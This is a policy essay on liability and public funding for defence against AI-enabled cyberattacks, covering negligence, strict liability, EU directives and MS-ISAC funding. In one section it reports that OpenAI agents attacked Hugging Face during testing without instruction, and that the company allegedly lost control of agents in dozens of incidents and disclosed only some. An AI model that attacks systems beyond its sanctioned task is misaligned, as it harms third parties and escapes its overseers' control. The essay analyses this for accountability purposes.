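In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, or between early December 2026 and early June 2027. OpenAI already has them. Its two Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy network, which is harder than the one Mythos Preview completed in April. For the forecast to come true, more companies would have to reach this level in the next six months.

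Attackers benefit most when an open-weight model catches up. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results, and the table compares them with those of the strongest closed models. The exploit tasks used real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The attack on the simulated company network required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

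| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks that ended with the model able to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The length of the head start depends on the task. Defenders with Fable 5 had no head start on simple flaws like those in the Amazon report, because older models could find them too. The head start was short for breaking into a weakly defended company network, which an open-weight model managed about three and a half months after Mythos Preview, though only once in ten attempts. On the hardest exploits, Kimi K3 had not begun to catch up. A delay therefore matters most for advanced exploit writing, and refusing to help with routine code review probably harms defenders more than attackers.

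The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so the table does not compare the tools that attackers could choose between in July. The public versions would have refused many of these tasks, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them, so an attacker may have done better with the weaker model. The results are also more than four months old, and open-weight models improve quickly. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark as a whole, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model.

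### Whether slow organizations use it

AISI recently estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. That head start is long enough to update a server or change a default password, but help has taken longer to arrive. The 2024 security program for rural hospitals took nine months to reach nearly a third of them.

Woodward and Rogoyski say the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Both sides can use this finding. If small organizations could have fixed these problems years ago and did not, another six months may change little, and the safeguards will have delayed honest defenders without any benefit. But most of the repairs are simple, so even a short delay could prevent many attacks if somebody helps these organizations make them. Holding a model back without providing that help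 is hard to justify. Wide release also depends on such help, because a town with nobody to run a model gains little from being able to download one.

The British government's annual survey of business defenses could provide an early test. In the latest edition, whose interviews predate Mythos Preview, 34% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. If the next edition follows the same schedule, it will show whether that share rose during the months when the strongest models were hardest to get.

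## The case for making those who could prevent the harm pay

Early access, subsidies and delayed releases all depend on a developer or a government choosing to help. Legal liability gives even a company that cares only about its own costs a reason to prevent attacks, because it must pay for harm that others would otherwise bear. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, made this argument in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. They wrote that if nobody holds companies accountable, "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions."

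Several parties besides the patients could pay for a ransomware attack on a hospital. The criminal carried it out, the hospital left a way in, a software vendor may have sold the flawed product, and an AI developer may have supplied the model that found the flaw.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge a loss to the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party may have done nothing shameful, but it must be able to recognize the risk and act on it. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, raises the same question about AI, asking whether some companies should bear more responsibility because of their "relative abilities to identify and mitigate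 risks."

An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose a hospital can cut its yearly risk of a serious attack by five percentage points by spending $250,000 a year on security. An attack would cost $10 million, of which the hospital would bear $4 million and patients, neighboring hospitals and others would bear the rest. The spending would save the hospital an average of $200,000 a year (5% of $4 million), so a hospital that considers only its own budget would not spend the money. But it would save the hospital and everyone else combined an average of $500,000 a year (5% of $10 million), twice what it costs.

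Suppose also that the vendor of the hospital's records software can remove a flaw for $2 million, which lowers the risk by two points at each of 500 hospitals. That prevents an average of $200,000 of harm per hospital, or $100 million in total, so each dollar the vendor spends prevents $50 of harm, compared with $2 for each dollar the hospital spends. The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider for attacks that use this flaw. The hospital's spending is still worth twice its cost if it deals with other weaknesses, such as stolen passwords. Ideally both would act, but a rule that makes only one of them pay for the harm may not achieve that.

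A law could change either decision by shifting only part of the loss. The hospital would break even on the security if an attack cost it $5 million instead of $4 million, so it would need to pay for only one-sixth of the harm to others. A vendor that currently pays nothing would break even on the fix if it paid for 2% of the harm. These shares are low because the vendor's fix is cheap and the hospital already bears much of its own loss. If the fix cost $80 million, the vendor would have to pay for 80% of the harm to break even.

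### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. By his test, the hospital is negligent if it saves $250,000 by leaving itself and others exposed to $500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

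The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both give a company reason to take the right amount of care if courts judge care correctly and the company can pay. Suppose the hospital's yearly risk is 8% without the extra security and 3% with it. The table shows the hospital's average yearly cost, including the $250,000 if the hospital spends it.

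| Rule | Without the extra security | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays only its own losses | $320,000 | $370,000 |
| Negligence | $800,000 | $370,000 |
| Strict liability | $800,000 | $550,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both make the security worth buying, but they differ in who bears the harm from attacks that happen anyway. When the hospital has done everything reasonable, patients and others still lose an average of $180,000 a year. The hospital must cover that loss under strict liability but not under negligence.

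Shavell also showed that liability rules affect how much of a risky activity a company does. Under negligence, an AI developer that met every reasonable standard of care would owe nothing, whether it released one dangerous model or ten. Strict liability would make it take into account the harm each release could still cause despite that care. This is a good economic argument for applying strict liability to the developers of the most powerful models.

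Making those who could prevent the harm pay for it creates two problems. If somebody else fully compensates a hospital for every attack, the hospital has little reason to protect itself, so courts usually award a careless victim less. The second problem is harder to fix. A developer would pay for attacks its model helped with but gain little from the attacks its model prevented, so it might restrict defenders more than it should. Safeguards already block some defenders, and the threat of lawsuits would lead developers to block more.

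### AI developers when a model acts on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any criminal telling them to. This makes it much simpler to argue that the developer should pay, because OpenAI alone designed the test and could have isolated or stopped it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint, against both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable"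 because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Foreseeability matters in many liability cases because courts rarely blame a company for failing to prevent something it had no reason to expect.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta argues OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive and its conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

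Even if California wins, the money may not reach anyone an attack has harmed. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could instead count each person OpenAI misled, which might produce a far larger total. California also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would make OpenAI change how it operates. The orders may matter more than the fines to a company of OpenAI's size.

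Public nuisance is a risky theory for a suit over a new technology. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the court did not think nuisance law should cover the sale of a lawful product. California has a better argument on this point because its complaint is about how OpenAI ran its own tests.

Members of Congress have proposed clearer rules for such cases. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). According to the sponsors' announcement, violations would bring civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would start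 only after 18 months. Because the draft is about unintended actions, it would probably not cover a model that did exactly what a criminal asked.

The Trump administration also favors liability, but under existing law, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued would work better than new rules. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), legal experts doubt that existing laws are strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful an AI company must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business that deployed an agent. For example, if a hospital's billing agent attacks an insurer's computers, the hospital may have given it too much access, and the developer may have trained it badly.

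### AI developers when a criminal uses the model

For most small organizations, the more familiar danger is a criminal who uses a model to break in. A lawsuit against the developer then faces several obstacles that California does not.

One objection to making a developer pay is that another person chose to commit the crime. Courts have often held that a criminal's act breaks the causal link between an earlier mistake and the harm. But American courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room can still be responsible if the stranger steals from the guest. A developer might be in a similar position if it released a model knowing that simple jailbreaks defeated its safeguards. It would have a much better defense if the safeguards were good and a skilled group spent weeks defeating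 them.

Car theft offers a partial precedent. In December 2025 the California Department of Justice announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia over selling cars that were easy to steal. The companies agreed to install a free security update and compensate eligible owners whose cars thieves had damaged. Thieves committed the crimes, but the manufacturers could have made the cars harder to steal at a fairly low cost. However, a settlement does not bind other courts, and this one compensated people who had bought the cars, whereas a patient whose hospital's computers are disabled by an attack has usually bought nothing from an AI developer.

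Proving which model the attacker used is often hard. If criminals used a developer's own service, the developer may have a record of their requests. If they downloaded an open-weight model, the only record may be on a computer that nobody will find. Victims also have to show that the model made a difference. If a weaker, freely available model could have found the same flaw, the developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

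In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court faced a comparable problem of proof. It let women sue the makers of a drug their mothers had taken decades earlier, even though the women could not tell which company had made the pills. Each company could be liable in proportion to its share of the market, which was reasonably fair because the pills were essentially identical. AI models differ greatly in ability and safeguards, so charging developers by market share would make a careful developer with many customers pay for harm caused by a careless one with few.

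A rule that depends on logs could also favor companies that monitor less. Careful monitoring of a service creates evidence for a lawsuit against the company that runs it, and a company that publishes its weights creates no such evidence. Developers might keep fewer records unless the law requires otherwise.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, which is difficult when the evidence about design and training is inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper on the risks of frontier development, describes developers' practices as "often highly opaque." Under the bill, a developer could not defend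 itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. If it released the weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, including harm from versions that others had modified.

Harm is catastrophic under this bill if it includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whether from a single event or in total over 12 months. The 12-month total matters for trailing-edge organizations because AI could do them enormous damage through hundreds of moderate attacks. But a clinic that lost a month's revenue would have to show that its case belonged to such a total or that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. It would also have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm, which strict liability doesn't make any easier.

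Members of Congress have proposed several other ways of treating developers:

| Proposal | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Treats AI systems as products and lets people sue in federal court when one causes harm |
| RISE Act, 2025 | Protects developers that disclose how their systems work from liability for errors |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, 2026 | Makes developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents |
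| CLAIM Act, 2026 draft | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers |

The Hawley–Murphy bill, which Graham (2026) reported in October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, is the most directly about hacking. Several senators argued that liability for the misuse of models would give companies more reason to combat cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, by contrast, developers could escape liability by meeting disclosure rules, while doctors, engineers and other professionals who use AI would stay liable for errors in their work, The Independent reported. This division of liability makes sense only for mistakes that a professional can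 notice. A doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis but has no control over a model that a criminal uses against the hospital.

The AI LEAD Act, in the text on congress.wiki, generally requires a person who claims that a design was defective to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable harm. Courts could apply this test to safeguards. If a criminal used a model, the alternative might be a classifier that would have blocked the request. The developer could reply that the classifier would also have blocked thousands of defenders. A court would then have to decide how many harmless requests a developer should block in order to stop one attack, and few judges or juries are well placed to do that.

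Lawmakers have found the details of developer liability hard to settle. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that included developer liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills moved toward transparency instead. A Senate draft reported in September would give AI firms a duty of care but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, criticized a blueprint for regulating frontier AI because it called for liability for severe harms but left others to turn that principle into a workable standard. A duty of care has the same weakness until somebody defines what a careful developer does.

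### Software vendors

In the hospital example, the vendor could prevent far more harm per dollar than anyone else, but American law makes it difficult to make the vendor pay for it. Software contracts usually disclaim responsibility for defects or cap what the customer can recover. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded thousands of flights in July 2024, Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue some of its claims, including gross negligence, to which such caps often do not apply. A small hospital would have the same kind of contract with its vendor and far less money for lawyers than Delta.

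The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, with a safe harbor for those that follow secure development practices. Congress has not adopted the proposal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a section on "unconscionable liability limitations," but the act applies to AI systems, not ordinary records software.

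People without a contract face a different obstacle, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. Courts worry that a single mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal damaged in the furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on the metal it could not melt while the power was off. Under this rule, most of Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers would struggle to get compensation from anyone for their lost orders, because the attack did not damage their property.

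The European Union has gone much further. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Several of its rules deal directly with the obstacles that stop American claims:

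- A manufacturer stays fully liable if a criminal exploited the defect.
- A missing security update can make a product defective if providing it was within the manufacturer's control.
- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its role in the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
- Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability to injured people.

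Under the EU's product liability directive, a patient in France whose treatment failed because criminals exploited a defect in hospital software could have a claim against the vendor. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses, and neither could a supplier that lost orders, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to personal property and loss of data not used for work. The directive would not help patients in London, because Britain has left the EU.

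The directive will also be slow to help people who depend on trailing-edge organizations. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product. A hospital that keeps its equipment for 15 years may be running software covered by the old rules until around 2040.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fills part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to act before anyone suffers harm. Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must meet basic security requirements and provide security updates for a support period that is usually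 at least five years. Fines for serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines don't compensate victims, but a manufacturer's breach of a mandatory safety rule can help an injured person prove a defect under the liability directive.

AI makes it harder for vendors to say they didn't know about a flaw. A company that has seen one of Anthropic's reports of a flaw in a library its product uses would have trouble convincing a court that an attack through that flaw was unforeseeable.

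European law still has a gap for AI developers. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by somebody's fault. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. The new product rules may not cover the incidents during testing, because those models had not yet reached the market.

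### Attacked organizations

American law puts more pressure on the organization that criminals broke into. Under HIPAA, the health privacy law, the federal health department can fine hospitals for inadequate security, up to roughly $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same rule. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA and normally receive none of the money from fines. Customers can sue a company that loses their data, but federal courts require them to show a concrete injury, and the theft of a record that nobody has misused may not qualify.

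Claims over physical injury avoid that problem but require medical proof that is difficult to establish. The mother of a baby born at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama during a 2019 ransomware attack sued the hospital after the child died. She alleged that staff missed signs of distress because monitors at the nurses' station were offline. Springhill denied wrongdoing. In such a case, a family has to show what doctors would have done if the computers had been working, and that this would have saved the patient.

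Several states protect organizations that take reasonable precautions. Ohio's 2018 law gives a business a defense against some data breach lawsuits if its security program reasonably follows a recognized standard. A 2025 Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they have a suitable security program. Those with fewer than 20 employees need only simple measures such as password rules and staff training. A 2021 federal law requires the health department, when it sets HIPAA fines, to consider whether a hospital has had recognized security practices in place for at least 12 months.

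These safe harbors are a form of negligence rule with a written checklist. A small firm can find out in advance what it has to do instead of learning it from a jury. But if the checklist is out of date, a firm could follow it, suffer a preventable break-in and owe its customers nothing. Most of these laws deal with stolen data, so they would not decide whether a patient can recover damages for delayed treatment.

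Towns are even harder to sue because many states limit claims against public bodies. If a resident did win, the other residents would pay the award through their taxes.

### Attackers

Under Calabresi's test, it would seem that the attacker should pay, because the attacker could prevent all the harm at no cost by not attacking. Criminal law already allows courts to order restitution. But victims usually do not know who attacked them, many ransomware groups operate from countries that will not extradite them, and the attackers whom investigators catch may have spent the money. Authorities sometimes recover part of a ransom. In 2021 the US Justice Department seized about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline had paid, but this did not compensate anyone for the fuel shortages that followed the attack.

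An absent attacker can also reduce what victims recover from everyone else. Some states divide responsibility among all the parties at fault, including a criminal who will never pay. In the hospital example, if a jury in such a state assigned 80% of the blame to the attacker and 20% to the hospital, the victims would collect $1.2 million of the $6 million they lost. That is slightly more than the liability needed to make the extra security worth its cost to the hospital, but the victims would still be missing $4.8 million.

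### Small defenders and open-source maintainers

Critics of liability worry that it would ruin the people least able to pay. A volunteer who maintains a popular software library could face a claim for thousands of times what the project has ever earned. A small clinic could close after one lawsuit, leaving its patients without a clinic.

European lawmakers have largely solved this for volunteers. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company puts such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in it. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts "open-source software stewards," organizations that support such projects, from its fines. From December 2027, it will require manufacturers that find a flaw in a component to report it to the maintainer and share the code of any fix they write.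 This could ease the shortage of patches, because companies that profit from a library would have to do some of the repairs. They may also send volunteers more questionnaires about security, though volunteers don't have to answer them.

The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts startups, universities, businesses that deploy models and end users. It also cancels contracts that make any of them cover a frontier developer's losses. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not affect a student who publishes a small model but would affect large open-weight developers. Some of those developers are in China, where an American court may be unable to collect. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States, which makes it easier to serve them with a lawsuit but does not guarantee payment.

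Small hospitals and firms are a harder case because their own precautions matter. Exempting them from liability would weaken their incentive to take precautions, but full liability may not give them enough incentive either. In the hospital example, the extra security makes financial sense only if an attack could cost the hospital more than $5 million. A clinic that would go bankrupt after losing $3 million cannot lose more than that, so even strict liability does not make the spending worthwhile. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. It is most severe for organizations below the security poverty line, so liability does the least to improve the weakest defenses.

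Mandatory insurance is one proposed remedy. A clinic required to buy insurance would pay a lower premium if it had better security, and its patients could claim against a solvent insurer. But insurers fear many claims at once and may refuse to cover the organizations most at risk, which could then be forced to close because they cannot meet the requirement. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by combining insurance with a shared pool. Each plant operator buys about $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Frontier AI developers and large software vendors could have a similar arrangement, though clinics could not afford one among themselves.

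A compensation fund would pay victims without making them prove who was at fault or which model the criminal used. The US vaccine injury program, funded by a small tax on each dose, works roughly this way. If each of the 500 hospitals in the example had a 3% yearly risk of an attack even after taking reasonable precautions, and each attack caused $6 million of harm to others, the fund would need about $90 million a year. Lawmakers could raise the money through a levy on AI developers and software vendors, which would spread the cost over all their customers.

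A flat levy compensates victims well but gives nobody a reason to prevent attacks, because a company pays the same whether or not its products are safe. Lowering the levy for developers and vendors that perform better in independent tests would give them a reason. Lawmakers could also combine the levy with lawsuits against large companies that ignored cheap fixes, and cap the damages. In the hospital example, a cap at 10% of the harm would still expose the vendor to $10 million in expected costs, five times the price of the fix. The fund could then pay the patients the damages above the cap.

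## The case for publicly provided security

A government can provide security itself, or pay others to provide it, as it does with fire protection. This could prevent attacks, whereas a compensation fund pays victims afterward, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to improve security at a clinic that could never pay the damages. The usual economic argument is that some kinds of security are public goods, meaning that many people can use them at once and it is hard to withhold them from anyone who hasn't paid. People buy too little of a public good because each hopes somebody else will pay. How serious this problem is, and whom the government should pay to solve it, depend on how one organization's efforts combine with everyone else's.

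### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of what people contribute. In a short correction two years later, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), he gave the formula for a case in which the smallest contribution decides everything: X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what member i contributes and X is what the whole community gets. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied three such rules to computer systems. For three members they are:

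- **Total effort:** X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- **Best shot:** X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

In Varian's model, each member chooses its effort xᵢ to maximize P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(X) is the chance that the system keeps working, vᵢ is what that is worth to the member, and cᵢ is the cost of a unit of effort. A member stops adding effort when another unit would cost it more than it would gain, regardless of how much the other members would benefit.

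Suppose three towns share an emergency dispatch network. (The numbers are invented.) An outage would cost the large town $1.5 million, the medium town $1 million and the small town $500,000. A unit of protection costs any of them $50,000 a year. With no protection, the yearly risk of an outage is 30%. One unit lowers it to 18%, two to 12%, three to 8%, four to 6% and five to 5%. The third unit is worth $60,000 a year to the large town (4% of $1.5 million) and the fourth only $30,000, so the large town wants three units. By the same reasoning, the medium town wants two and the small town one.

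| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the towns buy if each decides alone | Large town 3 units, others none | 1 unit each | Large town 3 units, others none |
| Yearly risk of an outage | 8% | 18% | 8% |
| What would be best for all three together | 4 units in total | 2 units each | 4 units in one town |
| Yearly risk of an outage | 6% | 12% | 6% |

Under total effort and best shot, the medium and small towns free ride, paying nothing because the large town's three units already protect them. A fourth unit would be worth $60,000 to the three towns combined, but no town gains enough from it to buy it alone. Best shot can also turn out worse than the table shows. If the medium town has already bought two units, the large town would have to spend $150,000 on three of its own for a benefit worth $60,000, so it buys none.

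Under the weakest-link rule, no town can free-ride, because none is safer than the least protected one. The small town stops at one unit because a second would cost it $50,000 and save it $30,000, so any further spending by the other two is wasted. Yet a second unit in every town would cost $150,000 in total and save $180,000. A grant of slightly more than $20,000 would get the small town to buy its second unit, and the other two would then buy theirs. The same grant to the large town would achieve nothing. The towns could also all remain unprotected, because one town's spending is useless if the others spend nothing.

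*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions on people. It found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot, as predicted. It also noted that people generally free ride far less than traditional theory expects, so the table probably understates how much the smaller towns would do.

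Varian also found that when members differ in how costly they find protection, a larger group tends to make a total-effort system more reliable. It tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds protection very expensive. A state that connects hundreds of towns to one network has this weakest-link problem.

### Services that can be shared and services that run out

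Writing a patch is close to a best-shot task, because a second patch for the same flaw adds nothing. Threat warnings depend more on total effort, because each extra sensor may detect an attack the others miss. The weakest-link rule fits a network where an intruder can move from one town hall to the next.

One town's use of a patch or warning doesn't reduce what is available to other towns, so charging for a warning shuts out towns that would cost almost nothing to serve. An incident responder, however, can't work at two hospitals at the same time, so someone has to ration responders' hours by price, by need or by who calls first. A government may still want to pay for responders, but its budget has to grow with the number of organizations it helps.

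The public-goods argument is also weaker where a town's failure harms mainly its own residents. In January 2024, attackers with links to Russia made water tanks overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, which has fewer than 5,500 people. *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (Tisdale, 2026), given to Congress, argues that such attacks are a national problem, partly because they shake confidence elsewhere and partly because more than 400 military installations rely on civilian water systems. The military's reliance is a good reason to protect the systems that serve those installations, but even if each installation relied on a different system, they would be less than 1% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States.

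For most of the rest, the better argument is fairness. According to Tisdale, security tools cost three to five times as much per person in small communities as in large ones. He compares the federal role to rural electrification in the 1930s, when private companies had not wired rural Mississippi and the government decided that people there should have electricity anyway. The choice of argument affects who gets help first. A program meant to limit spillovers would start with water systems that serve bases and hospitals, while a program meant to be fair would start with the towns least able to pay.

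### Security as public health

*Doctrine for Cybersecurity* (Mulligan and Schneider, 2011) judged that earlier approaches to security, including prevention and deterring attackers by holding them accountable, had not worked. It proposed treating cybersecurity as a public good and borrowing methods from public health. A companion article, *A Doctrinal Thesis* (Schneider and Mulligan, 2011), gave this approach two goals: producing security and managing the insecurity that remains. Earlier slides by Mulligan, published by the computing association USENIX, linked patching to herd immunity and also listed containment and direct assistance to users.

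Herd immunity is a good comparison for malware such as WannaCry, which copied itself from one unpatched computer to the next. Every patched machine was one fewer that could pass it on. The comparison fails for a ransomware gang that picks its victims. A neighbor's patches don't protect a hospital from such a gang, and they may lead the gang to attack the hospital instead if it is the easier target.

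The goal of managing insecurity applies to both kinds of attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) also takes this approach. The sprint is a volunteer effort that runs until December 10 and aims to help small operators of essential services such as power, water and medical care. The institute considers these organizations unlikely to run AI-powered defenses. It suggests disconnecting equipment they cannot protect and holding a "Day Without Internet" to practice running it by hand. These steps may help a utility with one operator more than another security product would.

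Public health also depends on measurement, where security is furthest behind. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, point out that nobody knows how many data breaches happened last year, or which defenses reduce risk across a whole population. Even "population" has no settled definition, since it could mean people, devices or organizations. They propose a national system for collecting data and testing what works. They think such tests could be easier than in medicine, because technicians can wipe and restart an infected computer. Until somebody runs these tests, public programs will mostly report their spending and membership.

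### MS-ISAC before and after September 2025

MS-ISAC, the warning and support service that CIS runs for state and local governments, began in 2003 as an informal network within New York's state government. The Department of Homeland Security started contributing money in 2005. By the 2020s MS-ISAC was receiving $27 million a year and serving roughly 19,000 public organizations for free, according to Government Technology. That comes to about $1,400 per member, far less than the cost of employing one analyst.

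In March 2025, CISA cut $8.3 million from MS-ISAC, more than half of its remaining funding for the year, according to CIS figures in Smart Cities Dive. The rest of the federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, when the agreement expired. CIS spent about $1 million a month to keep the services running and began charging for membership. Cybersecurity Dive reported that membership had fallen roughly 70% by mid-June 2026, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost their shared view of threats.

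Of the 1,592 member jurisdictions with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 still had free or discounted membership in June. CIS also offers a free tier called MS-ISAC Connect, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). States can cover all their local governments with one membership, and the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that 16 had done so by November. Small towns in those states don't each have to decide whether a warning service is worth its fee.

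CISA justified the cut by saying that MS-ISAC duplicated its services. But 83% of members said they would have difficulty finding alternatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*. Members who paid nothing had little reason to say otherwise, though. When Kentucky had to pay, it reviewed its programs and concluded that membership was not an effective use of its money.

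The loss of members seems to have reduced the number of organizations that receive warnings much more than the quality of the warnings. MS-ISAC still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, and Cybersecurity Dive described the declines in both as slight. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) says the quality of its threat information has not suffered. If so, most of the members that left had contributed little data, and sending them warnings had probably cost little. That makes the fee a poor way to save money on warnings, though it makes more sense for services that need staff. The *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from CIS gives the cost of its round-the-clock operations center as one reason for charging.

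Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June to restore funding for a cyber information-sharing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*).

When the agreement ended, CISA promised to support state and local governments directly, according to SecureWorld's *Federal Support for MS-ISAC Ends as CISA Shifts Cybersecurity Model* (2025). But after the November elections, Starks reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (2026) that the agency had cut its staff by nearly a third and was trying to rehire. Direct support from CISA relies heavily on staff time, so it was a poor substitute for a shared service while the agency was shrinking.

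### The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021 with $1 billion over four years. Participating states had to direct 80% of the money toward local governments. By August 2024, the program had paid for 839 projects in 33 states and territories at a total cost of $172 million, according to StateScoop's report on a Government Accountability Office review. That averages about $205,000 per project. The largest category, at $42 million, was identity, which includes two-factor login.

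The program's available funding then fell from $279.9 million in fiscal year 2024 to $91.75 million in 2025, according to the grants service OpenGrants, while the share that applicants had to pay rose to 40%. Its original authority expired in September 2025, and Congress extended it for a year without adding funds. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reported in September that the PILLAR Act, a House bill to continue the program through 2033, had stalled in the Senate.

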